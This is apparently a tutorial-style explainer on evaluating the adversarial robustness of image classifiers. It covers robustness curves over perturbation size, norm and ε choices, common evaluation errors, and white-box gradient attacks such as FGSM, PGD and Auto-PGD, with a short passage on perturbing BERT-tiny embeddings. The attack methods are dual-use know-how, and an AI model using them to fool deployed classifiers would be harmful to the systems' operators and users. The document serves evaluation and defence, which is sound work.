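# Measuring adversarial robustness with white-box attacks and accuracy curves over perturbation size

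## What the measurement is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained neural network misclassifies it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the evaluation images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

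Accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't measure how much a network's accuracy drops when an attacker alters its inputs. To measure this, an evaluator attacks the network herself, using its parameters to compute the altered inputs. She repeats the attack for a range of perturbation sizes and plots the accuracy that remains at each size. This plot is called a robustness curve. Reading it correctly requires a few definitions and an understanding of why a failed attack proves much less than a successful one.

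### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For images, the input x is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, and the output is a list of scores (logits), one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores from x using its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, θ stays fixed, and the attacker considered here can change only x.

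A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures the network's error on one input as a single number, which is high when the output disagrees with the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the network's scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. An attack holds θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input x, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. If the gradient's entry for a pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. That increase is small, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the increases add up when an attacker moves every pixel in the direction that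 raises the loss. The gradient predicts these changes accurately only close to x, so stronger attacks recompute it many times as they alter the image. The loss only guides the search, and an attack succeeds when the predicted class is wrong, whatever the loss is.

### What the attacker may do

Testing robustness requires a definition of "slightly". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard one, in which an input x′ is an adversarial example for x if the network misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most ε. The reasoning is that a small enough change leaves the true class the same (a slightly smudged 7 is still a 7), so a changed answer must be an error. Papers differ on whether the network must classify the original x correctly, but this doesn't affect the accuracy curve, because an input the network already gets wrong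 counts as an error at every ε.

The distance is nearly always a norm of the change δ = x′ − x. Suppose an input has three values and the attacker changes them by 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any one value | 0.4 |
| L2 | the Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L0 | the number of values changed | 2 |

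The same alteration has four different sizes, so a value of ε means nothing until the norm is stated.

Measured robustness depends on what the attacker knows as well as how much she may change the input. A white-box attack assumes complete knowledge of the network, including its parameters, so the attacker can compute the exact gradient. Real attackers often know less, but Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in security engineering that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The assumption also gives a stricter test, since a network that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, while the converse does not hold.

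The evaluator searches for bad inputs, rather than adding random noise and counting the errors, because random trials are poor at finding rare failures. In an example from the same guidelines, a system fails once in a billion cases, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who can follow the gradient can search for such failures directly.

### Robust accuracy and the ideal curve

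For every test input there is some smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. Call the size of that change r(x), in whichever norm the evaluator has chosen, and set it to zero where the network is wrong already. The network withstands every allowed change to x exactly when r(x) is larger than ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of the n test inputs for which this holds:

R(ε) = (number of test inputs with r(x) > ε) / n

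Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the ideal robustness curve, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines in the same way. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on unaltered inputs. It never rises as ε grows, because an input that can be misclassified at one ε can also be misclassified at every larger one.

A toy test set has four images, with r(x) equal to 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08. The network misclassifies the first image without any perturbation, so the curve starts at 75%. It drops to 50% at ε = 0.01, to 25% at 0.03 and to zero at 0.08. The area under the curve is 0.03, which equals the average of the four r(x) values because each of the n inputs contributes a strip of height 1/n and length r(x). The curve therefore gives both the robust accuracy at any particular ε and the average smallest change, a common one-number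 summary of robustness.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Computing r(x) exactly is intractable for most networks because it means ruling out every smaller misclassifying change in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers instead use an attack, which searches for misclassifying changes and returns the smallest one it finds. The size of that change is an upper bound on r(x).

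Suppose an attack on the toy test set works perfectly on every image except the third, where the smallest adversarial change is 0.03 but the attack finds nothing smaller than 0.05. The measured curve then takes its second step, from 50% to 25%, at 0.05 instead of 0.03. For any ε from 0.03 up to but not including 0.05, the measured accuracy is 50% but the true accuracy is 25%, because the evaluator counts the third image as safe when an adversarial example exists. The measured and true curves agree at all other values of ε.

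Measured robust accuracy on a given set of inputs can be too high but not too low, provided that the attack stays within its perturbation limit. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the network on the altered input, confirming that the answer is wrong, and measuring the distance from the original. An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the limit, but it may also fail because it stopped too early, started in a bad place, or followed uninformative gradients (gradient masking). The failure alone doesn't show which of these happened. Establishing a lower bound on robust accuracy therefore requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the limit for the inputs counted as robust.

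Attacking the same network with progressively stronger searches shows how far measured robust accuracy can exceed the true value. Mądry and colleagues tested an MNIST network that they had hardened against attack, keeping ε at 0.3 in the L∞ norm. The network scored 98.8% on unaltered images. Its measured robust accuracy was 95.6% under a one-step attack, 93.2% under a 40-step attack and 91.8% under a 100-step attack. Restarting the 100-step attack from 20 points lowered it to 89.3%. The network's parameters were the same in every run, so the figures from the first three attacks were too high, and 89.3% is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

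In one recent set of tests, a model's accuracy under a weak attack did not predict how much more it would lose under a stronger one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports tests on 42 encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of features, under L2 attacks of 10 and 200 steps. The rank correlation between the share of inputs that survived the short attack and the further loss under the long one was −0.006, where 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relation and 0 none. Even the longer attack can miss perturbations that would succeed, so the true robust accuracy could be lower still.

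The network in the MNIST example was hardened by adversarial training. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. Each step requires a new attack because the previous adjustment changed the network. An evaluator also tests an ordinarily trained network as a baseline to see how much resistance the hardening has added. The baseline is also a check on the attack, since an attack that cannot fool even an unprotected network is probably broken.

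### From spam filters to full curves

The curve predates the current interest in deep networks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) used it on spam filters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. They trained eight linear classifiers on 10,000 emails and tested them on 10,000 more, against a spammer who knew the weight each filter gave every word. The spammer could insert words typical of honest mail or disguise words typical of spam, up to a maximum number per message, and the researchers repeated the test with larger and larger maximums. Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one. Under attack, their performance fell to zero, with all the spam getting through, once the spammer changed between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter.

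A linear filter adds up word weights, so the best attack changes the words with the largest weights first. For the word-based inputs that the filters used, the measured curves were therefore the ideal curves, an advantage that curves for deep networks lack.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that earlier studies had mostly defined an attack for one application and measured the damage, which made their results hard to compare. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) traces the first attacks on linear classifiers to 2004. Gradient-based attacks on nonlinear classifiers followed, but the subject became popular only when Szegedy and colleagues showed that the deep networks then excelling at image recognition had the same weakness. By the time Biggio and Roli published their survey *Wild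 Patterns* (2017), the general method was to measure performance while increasing the strength of the attack, and the resulting plot was called the security evaluation curve.

Carlini and colleagues put the curve on their checklist in 2019, largely to catch faulty attacks. Later that year, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) gave a different reason for using it, which was that conclusions drawn at a single perturbation size may depend on the size and norm chosen. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 publications on adversarial robustness at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 still gave results for only one perturbation size. RobustBench, a widely used public leaderboard, also ranks networks by their robust accuracy at one fixed ε for each norm and dataset.

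In 2026, Scionis and colleagues examined what rankings at a single perturbation size miss. They ranked 20 hardened networks for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 10 for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) at each of ten perturbation sizes. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places somewhere in the range, and under L∞ all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Rank changes can exaggerate the differences between networks, because where ε is so large that every curve is near zero, a few images are enough to change the order. Among the L∞ curves, the researchers observed just one pair that changed places only beyond the leaderboard's usual ε, so a ranking at that size is probably a better guide to larger L∞ perturbations than the rank changes suggest.

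## Choosing the norm, the test inputs and the range of perturbation sizes

Before running any attack, the evaluator has to decide which system to attack, which norm to measure perturbations with, which inputs to use and how large an ε to test. A mistake in these choices can raise the measured accuracy from 17% to above 90%, even with the same network and attack.

### The system under attack

A deployed classifier usually includes more than a neural network. Other code may crop or denoise the image before it reaches the network, and a rule may withhold the prediction when the network's confidence is low. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the whole system. An attack on the network alone may produce changes that denoising removes and miss others that would survive it.

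Rejection rules also change what counts as a successful attack. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained networks to be confident on unaltered images and less confident as an adversarial change grows. At the largest change used in training, the target gives every class the same probability. The system rejects any input whose confidence falls below a threshold, which they set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. A successful attack must make the network misclassify an image with enough confidence to pass the threshold. Stutz and colleagues wrote attacks that raise the confidence of a wrong class, because an attack that only lowers the confidence of the right class would mostly find images that the system rejects.

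Scionis and colleagues tested this defence along with 29 others and measured a robust accuracy of 0% at the usual perturbation sizes under L1, L2 and L∞. This is probably because they looked only at the predicted class and did not apply a rejection rule. Training a network to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes does little to keep the correct class the most probable. The system that Stutz and colleagues proposed includes a rejection rule and could do much better.

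A system that refuses every input can never be fooled, so Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold becomes stricter (an ROC curve). They also point out that a system may be allowed to refuse adversarial examples but still be expected to answer when an ordinary input is noisy.

### Choosing the norm

The norm should reflect what an attacker could plausibly change. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for inputs made of yes-or-no features, because it counts how many features the attacker flips. For images, L∞ is a popular choice, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the small change it allows to each pixel. No norm describes real attackers perfectly, but Carlini and colleagues defend norms as a minimum test because a network that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Passing the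 test doesn't guarantee that the network will resist those attacks.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Shifting every value by 8/255, the usual L∞ limit, gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 limit can instead shift a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L∞ limit allows. Because each limit allows some changes that exceed the other, a model that resists attacks under one limit does not necessarily resist attacks under the other.

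Scionis and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 1,000 inputs for each network and norm, and ranked the networks by the area under their robustness curves. The table shows four of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with each network's rank under each norm and, in brackets, its measured robust accuracy at the usual ε. They gave no usual ε for L0.

| Norm used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
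|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 13th | 14th (7.8%) | 16th (62.7%) | 1st (66.7%) |
| L1 | 3rd | 1st (51.7%) | 3rd (62.2%) | 16th (35.7%) |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 2nd | 3rd (40.3%) | 7th (58.9%) | 15th (36.0%) |
| L0 | 1st | 18th (0.3%) | 18th (7.4%) | 18th (0.0%) |

The network that ranked first under L∞ ranked in the lower half under every other norm, though the size of its deficit varied widely. Under L1, its robust accuracy was 44 points below that of the L1-trained network. At the usual L2 limit, the two networks were almost equal, and their ranks differed only because of their accuracy at other values of ε. The network trained against three norms at once did reasonably well under L0, L1 and L2, but a leaderboard that used only L∞ would place it near the bottom.

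Rankings were more consistent across norms on ImageNet, where the same three networks finished in the top four under all four norms. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against L∞ perturbations, so the group included no networks trained for another norm that could have changed the order.

To support a claim of general robustness, an evaluator needs a separate curve for each norm. A narrower claim needs fewer curves. If the claim is only that a defence resists L2 changes up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that an L∞ attack may usefully expose a limitation but doesn't refute the claim.

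### Conventional values of ε

Most published results use a few standard limits on perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues list the following reference values for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

The fractions arise because image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that covers L∞ and L2 attacks, which partly explains why results in these norms are the easiest to compare.

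Evidence is mixed on whether people can see changes of this size, which researchers often describe as imperceptible. In the human trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted altered images more than half the time from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which concerns attacks on ballot images, treats changes below 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and 16/255 as unnoticeable in print. The threshold evidently depends on the images and on how people view them. For measuring robustness, it matters more whether people can still recognise the object, which is possible even when they notice the noise.

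### The test inputs and their sampling error

Test inputs should come from data not used to train the network, and a comparison should use the same inputs for every network. The attacker's goal may narrow the choice of inputs. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues note, the defender may care only about malicious programs that the network classifies as harmless. The test set should then contain only malicious programs.

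The evaluator should also keep the inputs that the network misclassifies before any attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a hardened ImageNet ResNet-101 that classified 71.0% of images correctly without an attack and 42.2% under one. Dropping the initial errors would raise the accuracy under attack to 59%, and the curve would start at 100% whatever the network's clean accuracy.

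Attacks are expensive, so many evaluations use only 1,000 inputs. Each point on the curve is then an estimate from a sample. For n randomly chosen inputs and a measured accuracy p, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy with 1,000 inputs, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about ±3.1 percentage points. The margin shrinks to ±1.9 points at 90% accuracy. With 10,000 inputs it is ±1 point at 50%, and with 100 it is almost ±10. Two other networks in the list given by Reznik and colleagues scored 60.1% and 62.3% on the same 1,000 images, a gap smaller than either margin. (Because the images were the same, an image-by-image comparison could still show that the gap is real.)

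The evaluator normally attacks the same inputs at every ε, so the sampling errors along a curve are correlated. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, most of the curve can be several points too high, even if it is smooth. The margin of error covers only the choice of inputs, not the adversarial examples that an attack misses.

### Choosing the range

The sweep should include ε = 0, where the measured accuracy must match the network's known clean accuracy. The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) tests an MNIST network with a one-step attack at seven evenly spaced L∞ limits.

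| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

Accuracy falls by only 2.4 points over the first interval but by 23 points between 0.20 and 0.25, so extra measurements would be most useful in the right half of the table. The sweep also ends too early, because the network still classifies 16.5% of the images correctly at 0.30 and the table doesn't show whether accuracy would reach zero or level off at larger perturbations. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the range until accuracy reaches zero, because an attacker with no limit on perturbation size could always replace the image with one from another class.

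The evaluator can find where a curve is steep by first running a coarse sweep that doubles ε each time. Scionis and colleagues used a more exact method to trace curves for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests one ε at a time. They estimated the smallest successful change for every input, then placed nine test points at percentiles of those distances and a tenth point at the usual ε. This puts more points where many inputs fail at similar distances. The attack's step size also has to suit each ε.

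The range of useful perturbation sizes has an upper limit. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.5 can turn any image into the same grey rectangle. The network assigns that rectangle one label, which is correct for at most one class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 can't exceed 10%, and any higher measurement means the attack has missed adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for MNIST under L2, where the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9.

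*Busting the Paper Ballot* contains an extreme example of such a miss. One network's measured accuracy was 0 at ε = 64/255 but 45.3% at ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. True robust accuracy never rises with ε, so it was still 0 at 255/255, and the attack had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

### When the image no longer shows its label

An altered image can lose its original meaning well below the perturbation size at which any image can be turned uniformly grey. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit after an L∞ change of 0.3, whereas a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Once an image is unrecognisable, its original label is no longer right, so it makes little sense to count the network's answer as an error.

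This already happens at the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ran AutoAttack on its best network, which classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked images correctly. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of these invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on a class other than the original label. The rest showed no clear object.

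Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. This is probably close to the largest correction that could be justified, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, not among its 7,371 successes. The three people were also members of the research team. And AutoAttack doesn't look for the smallest change that works, so a smaller change might have fooled the network on some of the 727 images while leaving the object recognisable.

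Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the altered images correctly, assuming that people would be right on every image the network got right. If this estimate is correct, 100% accuracy is the wrong target at this ε, because even a classifier as good as a person would not reach it.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives some later evidence of the same effect. In it, Fort describes showing a lecture audience two images altered within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. Two selected images show that this can happen, but not how often.

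Reznik and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a hardened network can replace human labellers in judging when an image has changed class. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which pairs of hardened ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time when it was one of the disagreeing pair. This figure is partly a result of the design, since a person who agrees with one network must disagree with the other. Better evidence comes from 17 other networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

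A network can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its original answer after a change so large that people no longer see the object (*A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, 2026). Such an image counts as a success on a robustness curve. The curve is therefore useful mainly for checking the attack once ε is so large that people stop recognising objects. An evaluator can find that point by asking people to label a sample of altered images at several values of ε.

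### Errors in the set-up

The most common mistake is to apply ε to normalised inputs instead of pixel values. Many networks take inputs normalised by subtracting the dataset's average from each pixel value and dividing by the dataset's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 to the normalised value changes the pixel by only 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255. The evaluator is then testing perturbations a quarter of the size shown on the plot.

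MNIST's standard deviation is 0.3081, so the same mistake would shrink an intended ε of 0.3 to about 0.09. In Inkawhich's sweep, accuracy at the last point would have been above 90% instead of 16.5%. He avoids the mistake by converting the image back to the 0-to-1 scale before adding the perturbation. Another solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so the attack always works on pixel values.

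An attack that doesn't clip pixel values to between 0 and 1 may make the network look weaker than it is, because it can use changes that are impossible in a real image. For example, adding 8/255 to a pixel with a value of 0.99 takes it to about 1.02, which is brighter than white.

An attack can also exceed ε when it runs in several rounds. Fort found this in an attack that Zhang and colleagues published against a defence he had co-designed. The attack limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds could take it to 160/255, which is enough to turn any image solid grey. Two of the attack's authors acknowledged the mistake. The original report put the defence's accuracy near zero, while Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 (a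 version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) when he kept the attack within its limit. However, he tested a stronger version of the defence, so the error doesn't account for the whole difference. Measuring the distance between each final image and its original would have revealed the error.

Rounding matters if the attacker has to deliver an ordinary image file. Programs compute adversarial changes as decimals, but an 8-bit file stores only whole brightness levels. An L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about 0.46 of a level, so rounding removes it entirely. The evaluator should round the altered image and then check that the network still gets it wrong. This step is unnecessary if the attacker can feed decimals directly into the network.

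Finally, the network must be in evaluation mode. Dropout, a training technique, switches off randomly chosen units on each pass. If it stays on, the same image can get different predictions, and the attack follows the gradient of a slightly different network at every step. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values, and in training mode it uses the average and spread of the current batch, so altering one image can change the predictions for other images in the batch. Testing the clean images twice, with different batch sizes, reveals both mistakes, because the predictions should not change in evaluation mode.

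### Inputs other than images

Some inputs have no natural ε. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as she likes as long as it still works, so the limit is on the program's behaviour rather than the size of the change. Audio is close to images in this respect, since it consists of many nearly continuous values.

Norms are harder to apply to text because words are discrete and cannot be changed by an amount such as 0.01. But language models convert each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an evaluator can measure changes to the embedding with a norm. To judge how large a given ε is, the evaluator can compare it with the distances between embeddings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the L∞ distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a small language model with 30,522 tokens. The smallest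 distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106.

The ε values tested in that work were 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens. They cover only attackers who can alter the embeddings directly, because an attacker who can only type has to swap whole tokens. A sweep would have to extend 15 times further to include even the closest token swap, and for half of the vocabulary the nearest swap is more than 0.106 away. Tokens with close embeddings can also differ in meaning, so someone would still have to read the altered sentences to check that their labels are still correct. A sweep over a network's internal activations needs a similar reference distance for each layer, because a change of 0.01 may be large in one layer and negligible in another.

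## Generating adversarial examples from a network's own gradients

After choosing the norm, test inputs and range of ε, the evaluator searches for adversarial examples. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They differ in how many steps they take, which loss they use, and whether they search for any perturbation within ε that causes a misclassification or for the smallest one that does.

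### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest of these attacks takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed shifting every input value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

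The method is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and is right whenever the score is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), the score is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. The attacker lowers the score by subtracting ε from the first and third values and adding ε to the second. At ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) and the score falls to 0.55, so the classifier is still right. At ε = 0.3, the input becomes (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) and the score falls to −0.15, so the classifier is wrong.

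Each unit of ε lowers the score by 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, the sum of the absolute weights. The score therefore reaches zero at ε = 0.9/3.5, or about 0.257. No smaller L∞ change can bring the score to zero, because the attack already moves every value as far as ε allows in the direction that lowers the score.

The same reasoning gives the smallest change in other norms, although the best direction differs.

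| Norm | Best way to lower the score | Fall in score per unit of change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | move every value by the same amount | 3.5 | 0.257 |
| L2 | move each value in proportion to its weight | 2.29 | 0.393 |
| L1 | move only the value with the largest weight | 2 | 0.45 |

The attack gets stronger as the number of input dimensions grows. If a linear MNIST classifier had 784 weights of size 0.05, an FGSM step of 0.1 would lower its score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random would typically change the score by only 0.14, because most of the shifts cancel out.

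Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model, logistic regression, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. The researchers took these results as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

### Where a single step fails

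When the loss is curved, the gradient at the original input can poorly predict the loss further away. Suppose an input has a single value, and changing it by d gives a score of 0.03 − 0.4d + d². The score is negative, and the answer wrong, when d is between 0.1 and 0.3. The slope at d = 0 is −0.4, so FGSM raises the value by the full ε. With ε = 0.2, the score falls to −0.01 and the attack succeeds. With ε = 0.4, the score is 0.03 again and the attack fails, even though a change of 0.2 is still allowed and would succeed. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise with ε, which true robust accuracy never does.

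A network of ReLU units, the most common kind, divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the original input and its FGSM example lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity explanation, though perhaps not decisively, since a line can cross many regions whose slopes are nearly the same.

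How much a single step weakens the attack depends on ε. Mądry and colleagues note that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as a longer search. At ε = 8/255, longer attacks were considerably stronger against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after a seven-step attack and 45.8% after a 20-step one.

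### Projected gradient descent

The multi-step attack in that comparison was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an L∞ limit, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a step size α, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
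4. Pull any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit (projection).
5. Clip pixel values to between 0 and 1.
6. Run the network on the result, and save it if it is the best so far.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out, then restart from a new random point.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula, in which Π stands for the projection and clipping:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

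The attack increases the loss by performing gradient descent on its negative, which explains the "descent" in the name. If a pixel's original value is 0.60 and ε = 0.10, its allowed range is 0.50 to 0.70. If the random start is 0.66 and the step size α is 0.03, two upward steps take the pixel to 0.69 and then to 0.72, which projection reduces to 0.70.

Under an L2 limit, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each entry, and projection scales down the whole change if it is longer than ε. If the change has a length of 0.6 and ε is 0.5, the attack multiplies every entry by 0.5/0.6. Clipping pixels to between 0 and 1 afterwards can't break the limit, because the original pixels lie in that range and clipping only moves altered pixels closer to their original values.

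### Step size and the best iterate

PGD can reach an adversarial example and then step away from it. In the one-value example with ε = 0.4, suppose the attack starts at d = 0 with a step size of 0.16. The first step reaches d = 0.16, where the score is −0.0084 and the answer is wrong. The slope there is negative, so the second step moves to d = 0.32, where the score is 0.0044 and the answer is right again. The slope there is positive, so the third step returns to 0.16, and the attack alternates between these two points from then on. After 40 steps it is at 0.32, so an evaluator who tests only the last point would record the input as safe.

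The remedy is to count the attack as successful if the network misclassifies any point along the way. But Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compare attack programs in *AttackBench* and observe that many return the last point even when an earlier one was better.

A smaller step size would also have prevented the cycling, but very small steps may not cover the allowed range. The 40-step attack on MNIST used steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4. At ε = 0.3 the allowed range can be 0.6 wide, and a pixel that started near one end of such a range could not reach the other.

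Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 iterations of PGD on four hardened networks with seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss tended to level off early regardless of step size, so the number of iterations is a poor indicator of an attack's strength. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

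At each check, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the previous check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. In the one-value example, halving the step size of 0.16 twice gives 0.04, and a step of that size moves d from 0.16 to 0.20, where the score is lowest. APGD also adds momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous one.

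### Random starts and restarts

A curved loss can have many peaks, and the one an attack climbs depends on where it starts. Restarting from different points gives the attack more chances to find an adversarial example. The evaluator counts an input as robust only if every run fails, so extra restarts can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on the loss gradient would find much higher peaks than PGD.

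Restarts still lowered accuracy on their hardened MNIST network. Using 20 restarts of the 40-step attack reduced it from 93.2% to 90.4%, while a single 100-step run reduced it only to 91.8%. The two findings are compatible because two peaks of almost equal height can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between a right and a wrong answer.

### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for PGD because networks train on it, but a higher cross-entropy does not always bring an image closer to misclassification. Suppose a network with three classes gives one altered image a probability of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others. It classifies this image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. If it gives another altered image 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for a wrong one, it misclassifies that image, although the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises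 cross-entropy would select the first image, even though the network still classifies it correctly.

The difference of logits avoids this. It subtracts the true class's logit z_y from the highest logit of any other class:

difference of logits = max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) − z_y

The result is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Researchers often call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in their attack.

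The difference still depends on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the prediction. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The table compares the losses on logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first, and on the same logits multiplied by ten.

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 50, 30, 10 |
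|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0.000000002 |
| Difference of logits | −2 | −20 |
| Difference of logits ratio | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both networks give the same answer, but the second network's cross-entropy is almost zero, and its gradient can become too small for an attack to use. The ratio is the same for both networks, but it needs at least three classes, or four for the targeted version, so it can't be used for a two-class task such as spam filtering.

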